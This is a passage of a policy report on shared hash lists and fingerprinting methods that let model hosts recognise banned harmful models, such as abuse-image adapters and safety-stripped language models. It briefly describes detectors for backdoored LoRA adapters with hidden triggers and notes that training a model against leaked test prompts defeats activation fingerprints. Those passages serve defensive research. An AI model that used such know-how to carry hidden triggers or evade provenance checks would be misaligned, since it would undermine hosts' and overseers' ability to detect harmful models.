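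Even for malware, some threats aren't yet known. SecurityBrief Asia reports that a scanner from another security company, JFrog, found 25 malicious models on Hugging Face that other scanners had missed. JFrog has an interest in making this claim, but attackers still get through. In May 2026, researchers found a malicious repository posing as an official OpenAI project, according to PCrisk's *Hugging Face Pushed Infostealer Via Fake OpenAI Repository*.

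When a scan finds an unsafe file, Hugging Face warns visitors and advises the owner to remove it. A warning makes sense for malware because few people want to download it. But someone looking for a model that digitally undresses people in photos would take the warning as confirmation that they had found one, so the host would have to block harmful models.

### Lantern: sharing more than hashes

Lantern, a programme the Tech Coalition launched in 2023, comes closer to dealing with the people behind the material. When a company finds child sexual exploitation on its service, it can send other participating companies a "signal", such as a username, a web address or a file's hash. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes how Meta shared signals about a man distributing abuse material. Microsoft acted against several Xbox accounts, and Block, a payments company, used the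 signals to find 18 Cash App accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases, payments that matching the man's files would not have revealed.

By the end of 2025, 31 companies had joined. They shared 983,602 signals that year, but only 6,941 of these were account information. The rest were 574,702 web addresses, 369,230 hashes, and 32,729 keywords and AI prompts.

Each company in Lantern reviews the signals it receives under its own rules, as GIFCT's members do, and Lantern does not block anything automatically. BSR, which assessed the programme's effects on human rights, warned that companies need dedicated staff to use the signals, and that legal pressure could lead them to act on signals automatically even though the programme is voluntary. In 2025 only five companies had connected their own software to Lantern, while 22 used its web interface and four had not finished setting up access.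 The Tech Coalition says it still needs to improve bulk handling of hashes and web addresses.

Lantern, unlike GIFCT, publishes how much action companies took because of signals other companies had shared. In 2025 they acted against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content, not counting anything the company that sent the signal had already done. These are minimum figures, because companies report them voluntarily.

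The totals for accounts and web addresses were much higher the year before, though the total for content was lower. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* counts 102,082 accounts, 135,077 web addresses and 7,048 pieces of content. Companies have since changed how they handle signals and record results, so the fall in accounts and web addresses may not mean that Lantern has become less effective. But those totals fell while the cumulative number of signals shared roughly doubled in 2025, which shows that a growing database need not lead to more enforcement.

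Lantern has also begun to cover AI tools. Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps*, published in June 2025, reports that since the end of March the company had shared through Lantern more than 3,800 web addresses of apps and sites that undress people in photographs. The number of AI-related signals in Lantern rose from 327 in 2024 to 5,641 in 2025. If Lantern counts each address as one signal, Meta supplied at least two-thirds of the 2025 total in under three months.

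Sharing these addresses should help other companies find advertisements and links they would otherwise miss, but the operators can set up new addresses. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reports that one network of nudify sites placed thousands of advertisements on Meta's services in a year, although Meta repeatedly removed them. Meta eventually sued the company behind the network. Lantern's report gives no separate figure for action against nudify services, so it is unclear how many of the 5,641 signals led another company to act.

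All 5,641 were web addresses from social media companies, so none was the hash of a model. The Tech Coalition planned to recruit more companies that offer AI products in 2026 and set up a group for them to work on sharing signals. Lantern already carries hashes of other files, so hosts that joined could use it to share hashes of the models they ban.

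## Can a listed model be recognised after its file has changed?

The lists at Thorn and Civitai match only exact copies, and people who share models routinely change the files for reasons unrelated to evading detection.

Researchers have looked for model fingerprints that survive these changes, and they can now identify the base model behind a variant quite reliably. Recognising one particular harmful variant among thousands of harmless ones is harder, and few researchers have worked on it.

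### Converting, quantising and merging

Different programs expect different file formats. Converting a model can leave every weight unchanged and only rearrange how the file stores them, but the new file has a different hash. A host could still recognise the model by reading the weights in a fixed order and hashing those instead of the file.

That would not help with quantisation, which changes the weights themselves. If a weight is 0.1234 and the compressed format allows only multiples of 0.05, the software stores 0.10. It rounds billions of other weights in the same way, so hardly any of the original numbers remain, but the model still works much as before. Quantisation is very common among safety-stripped language models on Hugging Face, where repackaged copies outnumber originals by more than two to one.

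Merging an adapter into its base model also defeats the hash, because no separate adapter file is left to check.

### Comparing adapters by their product

An adapter's file contains only what somebody added to the base model, which makes adapters the easiest case. Even so, comparing the stored numbers directly would be a mistake. A LoRA adapter stores two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA, where W is the original matrix. Here are two tiny adapters for a matrix with two rows and two columns:

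| | B (a column) | A (a row) | Product BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First file | 1, 2 | 4, 6 | rows (4, 6) and (8, 12) |
| Second file | 2, 4 | 2, 3 | rows (4, 6) and (8, 12) |

The top left number in the product is 1 × 4 in the first file and 2 × 2 in the second, and the other three numbers also match. If W has rows (50, 20) and (10, 30), both adapters turn it into (54, 26) and (18, 42). The two files produce exactly the same model, even though every stored number differs.

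Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, give the general rule. For any invertible matrix R of the right size,

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA

In the example, R is the number 2. Real adapters have wider matrices, so R can mix the columns of B as well as rescale them. Endlessly many different files can therefore hold the same adapter, so a fingerprint should depend only on the product.

Multiplying out the matrices gives a result that doesn't depend on R, but it is wasteful. For the GPT-3 matrix described earlier, the product has about 1,500 times as many numbers as the adapter stores. The product's singular values, which measure how strongly the adapter acts in each of its main directions, are a much shorter summary that also doesn't depend on R. However, they don't record the directions themselves. If someone reverses the sign of every number in B, the singular values stay the same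 while the adapter changes the model in the opposite direction. Putterman and colleagues therefore also built networks that shrink the two matrices before multiplying them, which keeps the directions with a manageable amount of computation.

If somebody has merged the adapter into the base model, a host with the original base can subtract it from the merged weights to recover BA. Quantisation makes this much harder because rounding can change the weights far more than the adapter did, as with FLUX.2 dev Turbo. Most of what remained after subtraction would then be rounding error. The adapter's regular pattern might still be detectable, but a host could not expect a simple match.

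### Fingerprints from the weights

Liu, Chen and colleagues describe the closest thing to a perceptual hash for whole models in *Graph-Embedded Structure-Aware Perceptual Hashing for Neural Network Protection and Piracy Detection*. Their system computes one code from a model's weights and another from a diagram of how its layers connect, then combines them. They trained it to give an original and its altered copies similar codes, and to give other models very different ones. Two models match if the distance between their codes is below a threshold.

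At a strict threshold, the system matched every fine-tuned copy in the test. It also matched every pruned copy, in which up to 90% of the weights had been deleted to make the model smaller. It wrongly matched 2.69% of 1,000 random pairs of different models, compared with 9.5% for an earlier method. When Liu and colleagues added strong random noise to half of a model's weights, the system caught only 60% of the altered copies. Loosening the threshold raised this to 93% but also raised false matches to 10.45%. Perceptual hashes of pictures have the same trade-off. All the models were for vision tasks, and most were small by current standards. Liu and colleagues leave language models to future work.

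HuRef, a 2024 method for language models, has two ways of comparing models. The simpler one treats all of a model's weights as one long list and calculates the cosine similarity between two models' lists. The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Once a developer has finished the main training, further training usually changes this direction very little. But someone can rearrange a model's internal parts without affecting its answers, which makes this comparison unreliable. HuRef's other measure uses combinations of weights that such rearrangements do not change. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), HuRef then turns the result into a picture that people can compare by eye, and uses a cryptographic proof to verify the fingerprint.

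Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, retested both measures on 56 models from seven families. They compared 14 source models with the rest, knowing which pairs were related, and counted a similarity of at least 0.5 as a match. The simple measure found 91.7% of the related pairs and the sturdier one 93.9%. Neither matched any unrelated pair.

The misses depend on how much somebody has changed the model. Vicuna, a chatbot made by training Llama 2 on a further 370 million tokens (words or parts of words), scored 0.994 on the sturdier measure. Code Llama, which had 500 billion tokens of further training, scored 0.02. Few people making harmful variants could afford that much training, so this weakness may not matter much. The score for one of three quantised models also fell almost to zero, which is more worrying because quantisation is common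 and costs very little. The simple measure could not compare the quantised files.

To use it, a host also needs the full weights of the listed model, which take up about 28 GB for the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. Companies would therefore have to share the banned models themselves, which hash sharing is meant to avoid. HuRef's more robust measure needs about 400 MB per model.

*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the fingerprint to eight numbers. For each layer, the method measures whether one large matrix acts mainly in a few directions or evenly in many, then averages the results within each of eight stretches of the model. On 29 pairs of models, this perfectly separated related pairs from unrelated ones. That accuracy did not hold on a larger set of 120 pairs, where the method,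 with a threshold of 0.9, found 90% of the related pairs and wrongly matched four of the 90 unrelated ones (4.44%).

Choosing a threshold is partly guesswork in all these methods. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Independence Tests for Language Models* by calculating a p-value, the probability of seeing such close agreement if the two models were unrelated. Training starts from random weights, and the order of a model's internal units is arbitrary. Unit 7 in one model should therefore resemble unit 7 in another only if both models came from the same starting weights. The test pairs each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model and checks whether the two units in each pair have the same position.

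Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. These included a mathematics model that had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as were used to train Llama 2 itself. Rearranging the units defeats the exact test, so they devised another that lines up the units first. It gives only approximate p-values, but it also works on models with different architectures. It identified which layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama model had gone into a smaller model.

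### Fingerprints from running the model

When a language model processes a sentence, each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations. REEF, published in 2025, runs the same 200 sentences through two models and compares the activations at one layer. In the retest by Tang and colleagues, REEF matched every related pair, but also all 672 unrelated pairs.

Part of the problem is that REEF's similarity statistic is unreliable when each sentence produces thousands of numbers and there are only 200 sentences. Tang and colleagues applied it to two sets of random numbers and got a similarity of 0.976, while a corrected version gave 0.001. But even with the correction, seven unrelated models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 when compared with one another. When the researchers replaced the models' weights with random ones, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so training had apparently added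 to the similarity. Models that learn from similar text seem to end up with similar activations.

A higher threshold would help, but not enough. One small Qwen model was more similar to an unrelated model (0.685) than to its own chat version (0.674). Results were somewhat better on the 29 pairs tested by He and colleagues, where REEF scored a related pair higher than an unrelated one 89% of the time. That might be useful to an investigator comparing two models, but not to a host checking every upload.

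Tang and colleagues propose measuring how much each layer changes the activations, instead of the activations themselves. Their method, TrFP, found all 98 related pairs and matched none of the 672 unrelated ones. It also gave high scores to fine-tuned, pruned, quantised and merged versions. Each fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 MB. These results are very good, but they come from the method's designers.

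They also tested training a model to avoid a match. If the person training it knew the test sentences, the similarity fell close to −1, the lowest possible score. If not, it stayed above the threshold. A developer protecting a single model can easily keep 200 sentences secret. A group of hosts would find this harder because they would all need the same sentences to produce comparable fingerprints, and a leak from any one host would let people train models to avoid a match.

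Other methods need only the model's answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models thousands of short random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. Unrelated models also do this fairly often, so the test reports a match only if the suspect model agrees with its supposed parent significantly more often than with any of a set of control models. Across two collections with more than 600 models in total, the test found 80 to 90% of the derived models, and 90 to 95% of its matches were correct.

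Adding prompts did not always help, because as the test became more sensitive it also began to pick up similarities unrelated to ancestry. Two medical models from different developers, for example, may give much the same answers. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four random controls in the more varied collection, fewer than 10% of matches were correct. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. The test's great advantage is that it works on a service that runs models without releasing their weights. The number of prompts needed may also fall, since *Stemma* (2026) builds its fingerprints from just 40 exam questions per model.

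### Structure, and a tool that searches

In *ShadowGenes*, Schulz and Evans (2025) identify a model's family from the sequence of operations a computer carries out to run it, ignoring the weights. Their security company, HiddenLayer, had downloaded more than 50,000 models to test another tool, and staff noticed that they could tell a model's family from a diagram of these operations. They wrote signatures for the patterns that repeat in each family. One image-recognition model showed the same pattern in three file formats, so conversion does not hide it. When a new family of language models appeared, they had signatures for it within an hour.

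Schulz and Evans give no error rates, and a signature for one model family sometimes matched a related family. A bigger limitation for a list of banned variants is that ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not its operations, so a harmful fine-tune has the same signature as its base model and that model's harmless fine-tunes.

The most practical tool so far is the free Model Provenance Kit from Cisco, the networking company. It first compares the models' technical descriptions and, if these are inconclusive, takes five measurements from the weights. It leaves out the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, because unrelated models often share one. Cisco tested it on 111 pairs of models, some chosen to be difficult. It found every ordinary fine-tuned or quantised copy but got four pairs wrong, which Cisco attributes to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to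 four layers.

Cisco's toolkit can also search for a single model in a database of fingerprints, much as a host would check an upload against a hash list. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), the first version of the database covered roughly 150 base models. A host could use it to learn that an upload comes from Llama, but the database has no entries for harmful variants.

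| Method | What it compares | Test pairs | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual hash (Liu and colleagues) | Weights and structure | 1,000 random pairs for false matches; separate tests of altered copies | 100% of fine-tuned and pruned copies | 2.69% |
| HuRef's sturdier measure (Tang and colleagues) | Weights | 98 related, 672 unrelated | 93.9% | None |
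| REEF (Tang and colleagues) | Activations | 98 related, 672 unrelated | 100% | 100% |
| TrFP (Tang and colleagues) | Changes in activations | 98 related, 672 unrelated | 100% | None |
| Eight-number fingerprint (He and colleagues) | Weights | 30 related, 90 unrelated | 90% | 4.44% |

### Ancestry is not harm

Much of this research began as a way to protect intellectual property. A developer wants to know whether a rival's supposedly new model is a copy of its own, so a method succeeds if it connects a variant to its base. A host with a list of banned variants needs to know what somebody added to the base model, because it already expects an upload to come from Llama or Qwen, as thousands of harmless models do.

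The better a method is at recognising ancestry, the less it may reveal about whether a model is dangerous. On TrFP's scale, a version of Llama 2 trained on financial text scored 0.9996 against the original, and the chatbot Vicuna scored 0.9998. A version trained to write fraudulent emails would presumably score about the same. The test by Zhu and colleagues counts two models as related if they share an ancestor. Twelve of their 21 models were fine-tuned from Llama 2, and pairs among those twelve make up 66 of the 69 related pairs. If one of the twelve had been on a list of banned models, the test would have flagged the other eleven.

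A Cisco study of NVIDIA's models makes the same distinction. NVIDIA built some of its Nemotron models on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and others on Llama or its own base models. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don’t have passports*, used Cisco's kit to find each model's 15 nearest neighbours in a catalogue of 184. Qwen models made up 12.0% of the catalogue, but 20.9% of the neighbours of the Qwen-based Nemotrons and none of the neighbours of the Llama-based ones. A separate fingerprint based on behaviour gave the same ordering. Traces of Qwen therefore survived retraining and release under another company's name. But Chang and colleagues warn that ancestry does not show whether a model inherited any particular vulnerability or behaviour; finding that out requires testing the model.

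Identifying an upload's ancestry could still be a useful first step. Once a host knows the base model, it can subtract the base's weights from the upload's and compare the result with the listed variant's difference from the same base. This would apply the method in the adapter example to whole models. The tests in the table don't measure how well this would work, because they count a match between any two related models as correct.

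A few methods are designed to identify what an adapter adds by examining its weights directly. Putterman and colleagues trained networks to predict facts about an image adapter from its weights, such as whether the person it imitates has a beard. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for adapters with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains some trigger. The detector uses 20 numbers calculated from each adapter's BA. It classified all the test adapters correctly for three families of language model, and nobody had to guess the trigger.

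The work most relevant to child safety comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Moderators can't test a suspicious image adapter by generating pictures with it, because the pictures may be illegal, so *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examines only the adapter's weights. For each layer, the method calculates the direction in which BA pushes the model's output most strongly. It then combines these directions and passes them to a simple classifier, without running the model.

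The researchers used only harmless adapters. They trained 957 of them for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, on subjects such as birds, textures and faces of different ages, and varied the training settings at random so that the classifier could not rely on them. On average across seven subjects, the classifier had a 0.976 probability of ranking an adapter of the right kind above one of another kind, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For telling apart adapters trained on the faces of children, youths and adults, the figure was 0.993. Adding noise, rescaling the adapter or storing it less precisely did not destroy the signal. Results were similar for two newer image generators, though each needed its own classifier.

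This is much closer to what a host needs, and it could catch new, unlisted adapters. But the experiment detects the subject of the training pictures and does not detect abuse. An adapter a parent made from family photographs would presumably look child-related too. A host would have to combine this signal with one for sexual content, and the researchers could not train on that combination.

### False alarms among millions of models

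Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when nearly all models are harmless. If a host has 2.9 million models and 5,000 of them are targets, about one in 580, a matcher that finds 90% of the targets will correctly flag 4,500 models. The share of its flags that are correct then depends almost entirely on how often it wrongly flags the other 2,895,000.

| Harmless models wrongly flagged | Number of false flags | Share of all flags that are right |
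|---|---|---|
| 4.44% | About 128,500 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 2,895 | 61% |
| 0.01% | About 290 | 94% |

The top row uses He and colleagues' results from their larger test. A matcher that seems reasonably accurate on 120 pairs would be useless here, since about 29 of every 30 flags would be wrong. The same problem affects the 90 to 95% correct matches that Nikolić and colleagues report. In the larger of their two collections, 383 of the 531 models were derived from others. If only one in 580 were a target, the same test's matches would be correct much less often.

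A flawless ancestry test wouldn't solve this. Suppose the 5,000 targets come from popular base models that also have 500,000 harmless descendants on the site. A test that correctly flagged every descendant would find all the targets, but only about 1% of the models it flagged would be targets.

The rates in the base-rate example are per model, whereas most studies report errors per pair. A host must compare each upload with every entry on the list. With 5,000 entries and a false-match rate of 0.01% per pair, about 39% of harmless models would match at least one entry if the errors were independent. The true figure would probably be lower, because many entries would resemble one another and tend to produce the same false matches. But to be sure of wrongly flagging no more than 0.01% of harmless models, the host would need a false-match rate of about one in 50 million per pair. He and colleagues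 say that accidental matches in large collections still need work.

None of the tests in the table is large enough to establish rates like these. TrFP made no false matches in 672 unrelated pairs, but by the rule of thumb used for Invoke's uploads, that is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.45%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 unrelated pairs without an error. A host can also control false matches by requiring very low p-values from Zhu and colleagues' method, but these are evidence only about ancestry.

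A large host could measure the error rate by comparing a trial list with its whole collection and having people check a random sample of the flags. It could then publish the share that were wrong. Until someone does this, hosts should treat the two kinds of match differently. A SHA-256 match is practically certain to be the same file, so a host that has decided to ban the model can block it automatically. A fingerprint match should instead prompt a person to review the model.

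## Who decides that a model belongs on the list, and on what evidence?

A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but it can't show that the first one was listed correctly. A reviewer can watch a terrorist video, look for a logo and hear whether the speaker calls for violence. A model file contains only numbers, so the reviewer has to infer what the model is for from its maker's description, its training data or its outputs.

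The decision can be hard even with all of this evidence. Hugging Face had plenty of evidence about GPT-4chan, a racist language model that it blocked in 2022. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024), a study of how hosts make and enforce their rules, describes the case. The model's maker presented it in a video subtitled "This is the Worst AI Ever". He had trained it on a published collection of more than 130 million posts from 4chan's politics board, and he let it post there more than 30,000 times. A graduate student tried the online demo with four harmless tweets. One reply was only a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

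Three days after the model went up, Hugging Face's chief executive called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but offered to keep the model online if its maker added warnings and switched off the features that let people use it without technical skill. The company had no content policy that covered the case, and its staff eventually decided to block the model completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers could indeed use the same model to study or detect hate speech. Gorwa and Veale argue that models are unusually hard to moderate because they contain content, as a video does, but are also tools with no fixed use.

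### What the maker says

The way a model is advertised is the easiest evidence to collect. Civitai bans tools designed to undress people, and Portnoff and Simpson report that its moderators search titles and descriptions for signs of that purpose. Its software also checks file names, tags and sample pictures for signs that a model involves minors. Civitai had removed 19 undressing tools by April 2025.

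Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also uses a test of purpose, covering anything "made or adapted for use for creating" child abuse images, or for helping to create them. The government's factsheet says the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers whose models others misuse. A list with the same rule would exclude ordinary image generators.

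The test fails when the maker doesn't state a purpose, or when someone else hides it, as the archivists did with Civitai's banned adapters. A file also tends to lose its advertising when it moves. Invoke said it could not reliably tell a model built to undress people from one that was merely able to, because it never saw how the provider had promoted the model. Its customers uploaded a file and could leave the name and description blank.

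If Civitai finds an adapter whose page offers to undress classmates, it can save the page as evidence and add the file's hash to a shared list with a label. With such an entry, Invoke could have blocked a file it had no way to judge by itself.

### What the model learned from

Training data is stronger evidence, at least for child abuse models, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason to publish a model fine-tuned on abuse images.

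A reviewer can't easily tell whether a model was trained on abuse images, because the model file doesn't include its training pictures. The reviewer would need an admission from the maker or the pictures themselves, perhaps from a police seizure. Civitai has considered asking uploaders to confirm that they cleaned their training data, and Portnoff and Simpson suggest that a host could reject models whose makers give vague or apparently false answers. Such questions may make careful developers more careful, but somebody who trained a model on abuse images would presumably lie. The UK AI Security Institute's method of examining an adapter's weights could eventually help, but so far it has detected the subject of the training pictures without showing whether they were abusive.

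Innocent training data doesn't prove that a model is harmless. An image generator trained on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children may be able to combine the two. An adapter that reproduces a classmate's likeness may have learned from 20 holiday photographs, while the base model supplies the sexual content. A reviewer who saw only the photographs would have no reason to list the adapter.

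### What the model can do

Testers who run a model don't have to trust its maker. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the July investigation that Senator Hassan cited, shows how simple such a test can be. On 25 June, the researchers tested the models behind the image-editing Spaces ranked highest by default on Hugging Face. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person, to avoid harming a real one, and a single plain request to remove some of the person's clothing. Seven of the top nine complied.

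Nine is a small sample, and the ranking measures relevance, which may differ from popularity. But the researchers did not try to trick the models, so the two that did not comply might have complied with different wording. Only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited showed any sign of checking their output. Of the requests that people sent to the researchers' own Spaces, 6.7% targeted a minor.

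On 5 August AI Forensics added that it had built a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can make intimate images without consent. The researchers ran it on Hugging Face's Spaces to find those that could. They concluded that automatic detection is technically feasible and that deploying it would substantially reduce the risks. Before relying on the prototype, a host would need to know how many capable apps it misses and how often it flags harmless ones.

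Spaces are also easier to test than downloads, because the model is already running. To test a file, the host first has to load it on suitable hardware, and an adapter needs the right base model too. Civitai, which lacked the hardware to test every upload, had looked into running each model on a fixed set of prompts and checking the resulting images with software.

The larger problem is that a capability test would put too many models on the list. Stable Diffusion 1.5 can produce child abuse images, and Portnoff and Simpson add that in November 2024 it was the most popular base model among offenders on dark-web abuse forums. If capability is enough, this model belongs on the list, along with a great many of its descendants and the seven image editors, which people presumably also use to change backgrounds and repair old photographs.

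The three kinds of evidence often point in different directions:

| Model | Stated purpose | Training data | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse adapter with no description | Reveals nothing | Damning, if a reviewer can find it | Damning, but testing may be illegal |
| Adapter of a classmate, made from holiday photographs | Often reveals nothing | Looks innocent | Depends largely on the base model |
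| General image editor that undresses people on request | Innocent | Usually unknown | Harmful |
| GPT-4chan | A prank | Hateful posts | Harmful, with some research value |

A narrow list, covering only models built or adapted for abuse, would leave out image editors, which may be the easiest way to make a fake nude. A broad list would include them but also ban a lot of ordinary software. It would also be hard to persuade hosts to use it, since they would have to remove some of their most popular models.

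The choice is less stark if hosts use other measures for general-purpose tools. When a model runs on the host's own servers, as in a Space, the host can check each picture before the user sees it. For this reason, Civitai lets people use certain models only on its servers, where it also applies an add-on that suppresses chosen concepts. It hopes to extend the add-on to downloadable models, but someone with a private copy could probably remove it. Filtering is therefore a good measure for the Spaces that AI Forensics tested, but much less effective once someone downloads the same models.

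### When the test itself is a crime

Testing whether a model can generate child abuse images is difficult because a successful test creates an illegal image. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains that British law banned creating or possessing this material in all contexts, so most companies had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods. For example, a tester might check separately whether a model can draw naked adults and whether it can draw children, then infer that it could combine them. Most capable image generators without filters would fail that check, so it would not identify which ones someone had adapted for abuse. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* includes a commitment to work with law enforcement where possible, so that companies can test models legally before hosting them.

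The British government has created a way to permit direct tests of models. Its original bill let ministers authorise tests of child abuse image generators. In November 2025 it proposed extending this to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). In a memorandum published by UK Parliament, the government argued that developers could not otherwise tell when their safeguards failed. The press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. A minister told the House of Lords that the government will be able to change which offences the testers' defence covers (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*).

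The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but according to the factsheet, organisations also need the Secretary of State's permission to hold and test these models. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police, notes that only some of the Act took effect on 29 June. Most of the rest takes effect on dates that ministers choose under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The new offence of possessing an abuse model was still not in force in late August.

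Reviewers will need legal protection simply to keep a banned model as evidence. The Act provides a defence for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime. This might well cover someone who checks entries for a hash list, but they would have to prove it after being charged. The defence also applies only to possessing the model, and any pictures they made with it would fall under other laws. Few companies would want their moderators to depend on this defence, so explicit authorisation would be much better.

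British permission also doesn't change the law in the United States, where Hugging Face and Thorn are based. A shared list could prevent a lot of dangerous repeat testing. An authorised British charity could test a model once and send its hash and the verdict to hosts elsewhere, which could then act without generating any images themselves.

In December 2025 Thorn and AISI published a safety protocol for developers and hosts. Thorn (2025) describes it as covering every stage from training to hosting and moderating a model's use. According to AISI's summary, hosts should look for misuse, control access to models and have a process for responding to problems, and the protocol is meant to guide what they do with test results. AISI also lists unsolved technical problems, including how to detect abuse material reliably in training data and model outputs. Reviewers would need reliable detection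 in training data to judge a model by that data, and in outputs to test large numbers of models automatically. AISI cautions that testing base models before release cannot fully prevent misuse, since offenders can later modify open-weight models.

### Language models that don't refuse

Safety-stripped language models are harder to classify than abuse adapters because the same file can be useful to people with very different purposes. Their makers usually advertise that they removed the refusals, which may appeal to a security tester writing a working attack against a client's own system, a novelist writing a murder scene, or a fraudster.

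10a Labs judged 411 (25%) of the 1,643 programs built on these models explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 (75%) ambiguous, meaning they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Of the 1,643, 37% were general-purpose chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were programs that process documents. The rest included role-play, storytelling and coding tools.

About 263 programs (16 per cent of 1,643) are malicious. Even if every cybersecurity tool were among them, nearly 150 would belong to other categories, so a host couldn't separate good uses from bad by the type of program. The malicious group is also broader than it may sound, because it includes programs whose content specifically exploits the lack of safeguards.

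10a Labs points out that even in the ambiguous programs, somebody deliberately chose a model without safeguards, but security testers and novelists make the same choice. The figures also count programs, not users. One malicious program could do more harm than a hundred abandoned chatbots, or nobody might ever have run it.

Suppose a host banned the model family that powers 499 of these programs. If the proportion of malicious to ambiguous programs is the same as in the full set, the ban would affect about 125 malicious programs and 375 ambiguous ones. For most language models, such a ban seems hard to justify, particularly as the makers of the malicious programs could easily switch to another model. Acting against the malicious programs on GitHub would make more sense, because their purpose is much clearer there.

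If a model gives substantial help with a biological weapon, reviewers could reasonably list it for its capability alone, whatever its maker intended, because a single user could do enormous harm. But they should compare it with the base model and other available downloads. Listing it achieves very little if one of those gives the same help, and the case for removal is strong if none does. The testing needs specialists, and its results would be sensitive, so government institutes are better placed to run it than a host's moderators.

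### Mistakes and political pressure

Hugging Face's removal of the Xi Jinping voice models shows how a reasonable-sounding rule can lead to a bad decision. The co-founder objected to political use and impersonation, but those objections applied equally to the Joe Biden models that stayed up. One of the removed models was probably satire, since its name referred to Winnie-the-Pooh, a character that people in China have long used to mock Xi.

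404 Media reported the removals weeks after Hugging Face confirmed that China had blocked its site, a block the company called "regrettable". The timing looks suspicious, but it doesn't show that the company was trying to please the Chinese government. A small staff handling complaints one at a time could easily be this inconsistent without any political motive.

When only one site makes such a mistake, the effect is fairly limited, because the maker can upload the model elsewhere. If Hugging Face had added the Xi models to a shared list under the label "impersonation", other hosts might have removed them without learning that Hugging Face had kept the Biden ones. GIFCT's database acquired a similar imbalance from the United Nations' list of terrorist groups.

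Gorwa and Veale wrote in 2024 that model marketplaces fell between platform law and AI law, and were regulating themselves without clear legal direction. A list run by the same companies would have the same problem. Governments would have a reason to press for additions, since a single entry could remove an embarrassing model from several sites at once.

Wrongly listing a model would hurt some developers much more than others. If a chatbot is wrongly listed as safety-stripped, its developer loses downloads and perhaps some reputation. But someone whose adapter wrongly appears on Thorn's list is accused of making a tool for child abuse, and a host might report them to the police.

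### What would make a listing defensible?

These risks are better reasons to start with a narrow list than to have no list at all. A narrow list would cover only models that somebody built or adapted for a harm that almost every host already bans. It would include models for child sexual abuse and adapters whose makers advertise them for sexual images of real people. (Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also has a separate section on tools for making fake intimate images.) It would not include models for political impersonation, because hosts disagree about it and satire is common, or safety-stripped language models as a class.

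Reviewers could also require more than one kind of evidence. For example, an adapter's page might advertise abuse images, and an authorised tester might confirm that the adapter makes them when the base model alone does not. Neither a provocative name nor a capability the base model already had would be enough. This rule would miss some harmful models with blank descriptions, but it would make false accusations much less likely.

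People should review each entry before other hosts receive it. The workload looks manageable for child abuse models. Civitai received 13,156 reports in about a year. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take roughly 3,300 hours, or the work of about two full-time staff. Testing would add to this, and the reviewers would need support because the work is often distressing.

Appeals need material to review, and some of GIFCT's entries no longer have any. A model list should record who proposed each entry, who approved it and why, and keep a copy of the model where the law allows. The uploader should normally be told that the model is on the list, unless this would harm a police investigation. Someone who had no part in the original decision should hear the appeal. If the appeal succeeds, the list's managers need to tell every host that received the hash, because the model could otherwise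 stay blocked on some of them for years.

Hosts should also be able to record that they disagree with an entry, as GIFCT's members can. But so few of GIFCT's hashes receive any feedback that voluntary comments are a poor substitute for an audit. Outside audits would be a considerable improvement, and Thorn, which did not audit the figures it published from Civitai and Invoke, has since said that technical standards make them possible.

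If a list held only a few hundred abuse models, an auditor could quickly examine the evidence for every one. For a list of 10,000 models, the auditor could check 300 chosen at random, and finding no mistakes would suggest an error rate below about 1%. Auditors of an abuse list would need the same legal protection as the reviewers, at least if they had to handle the models themselves.

### Who may read the list?

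The auditors and the hosts need access to the hashes, but publishing them would help people who want the models look up surviving copies in the archivists' index. Publishing the labels would help them even more, because an entry marked as verified for making abuse images would be reliable confirmation that the model works. Civitai similarly worries that asking developers for safety information might guide bad actors to the models without proper safeguards.

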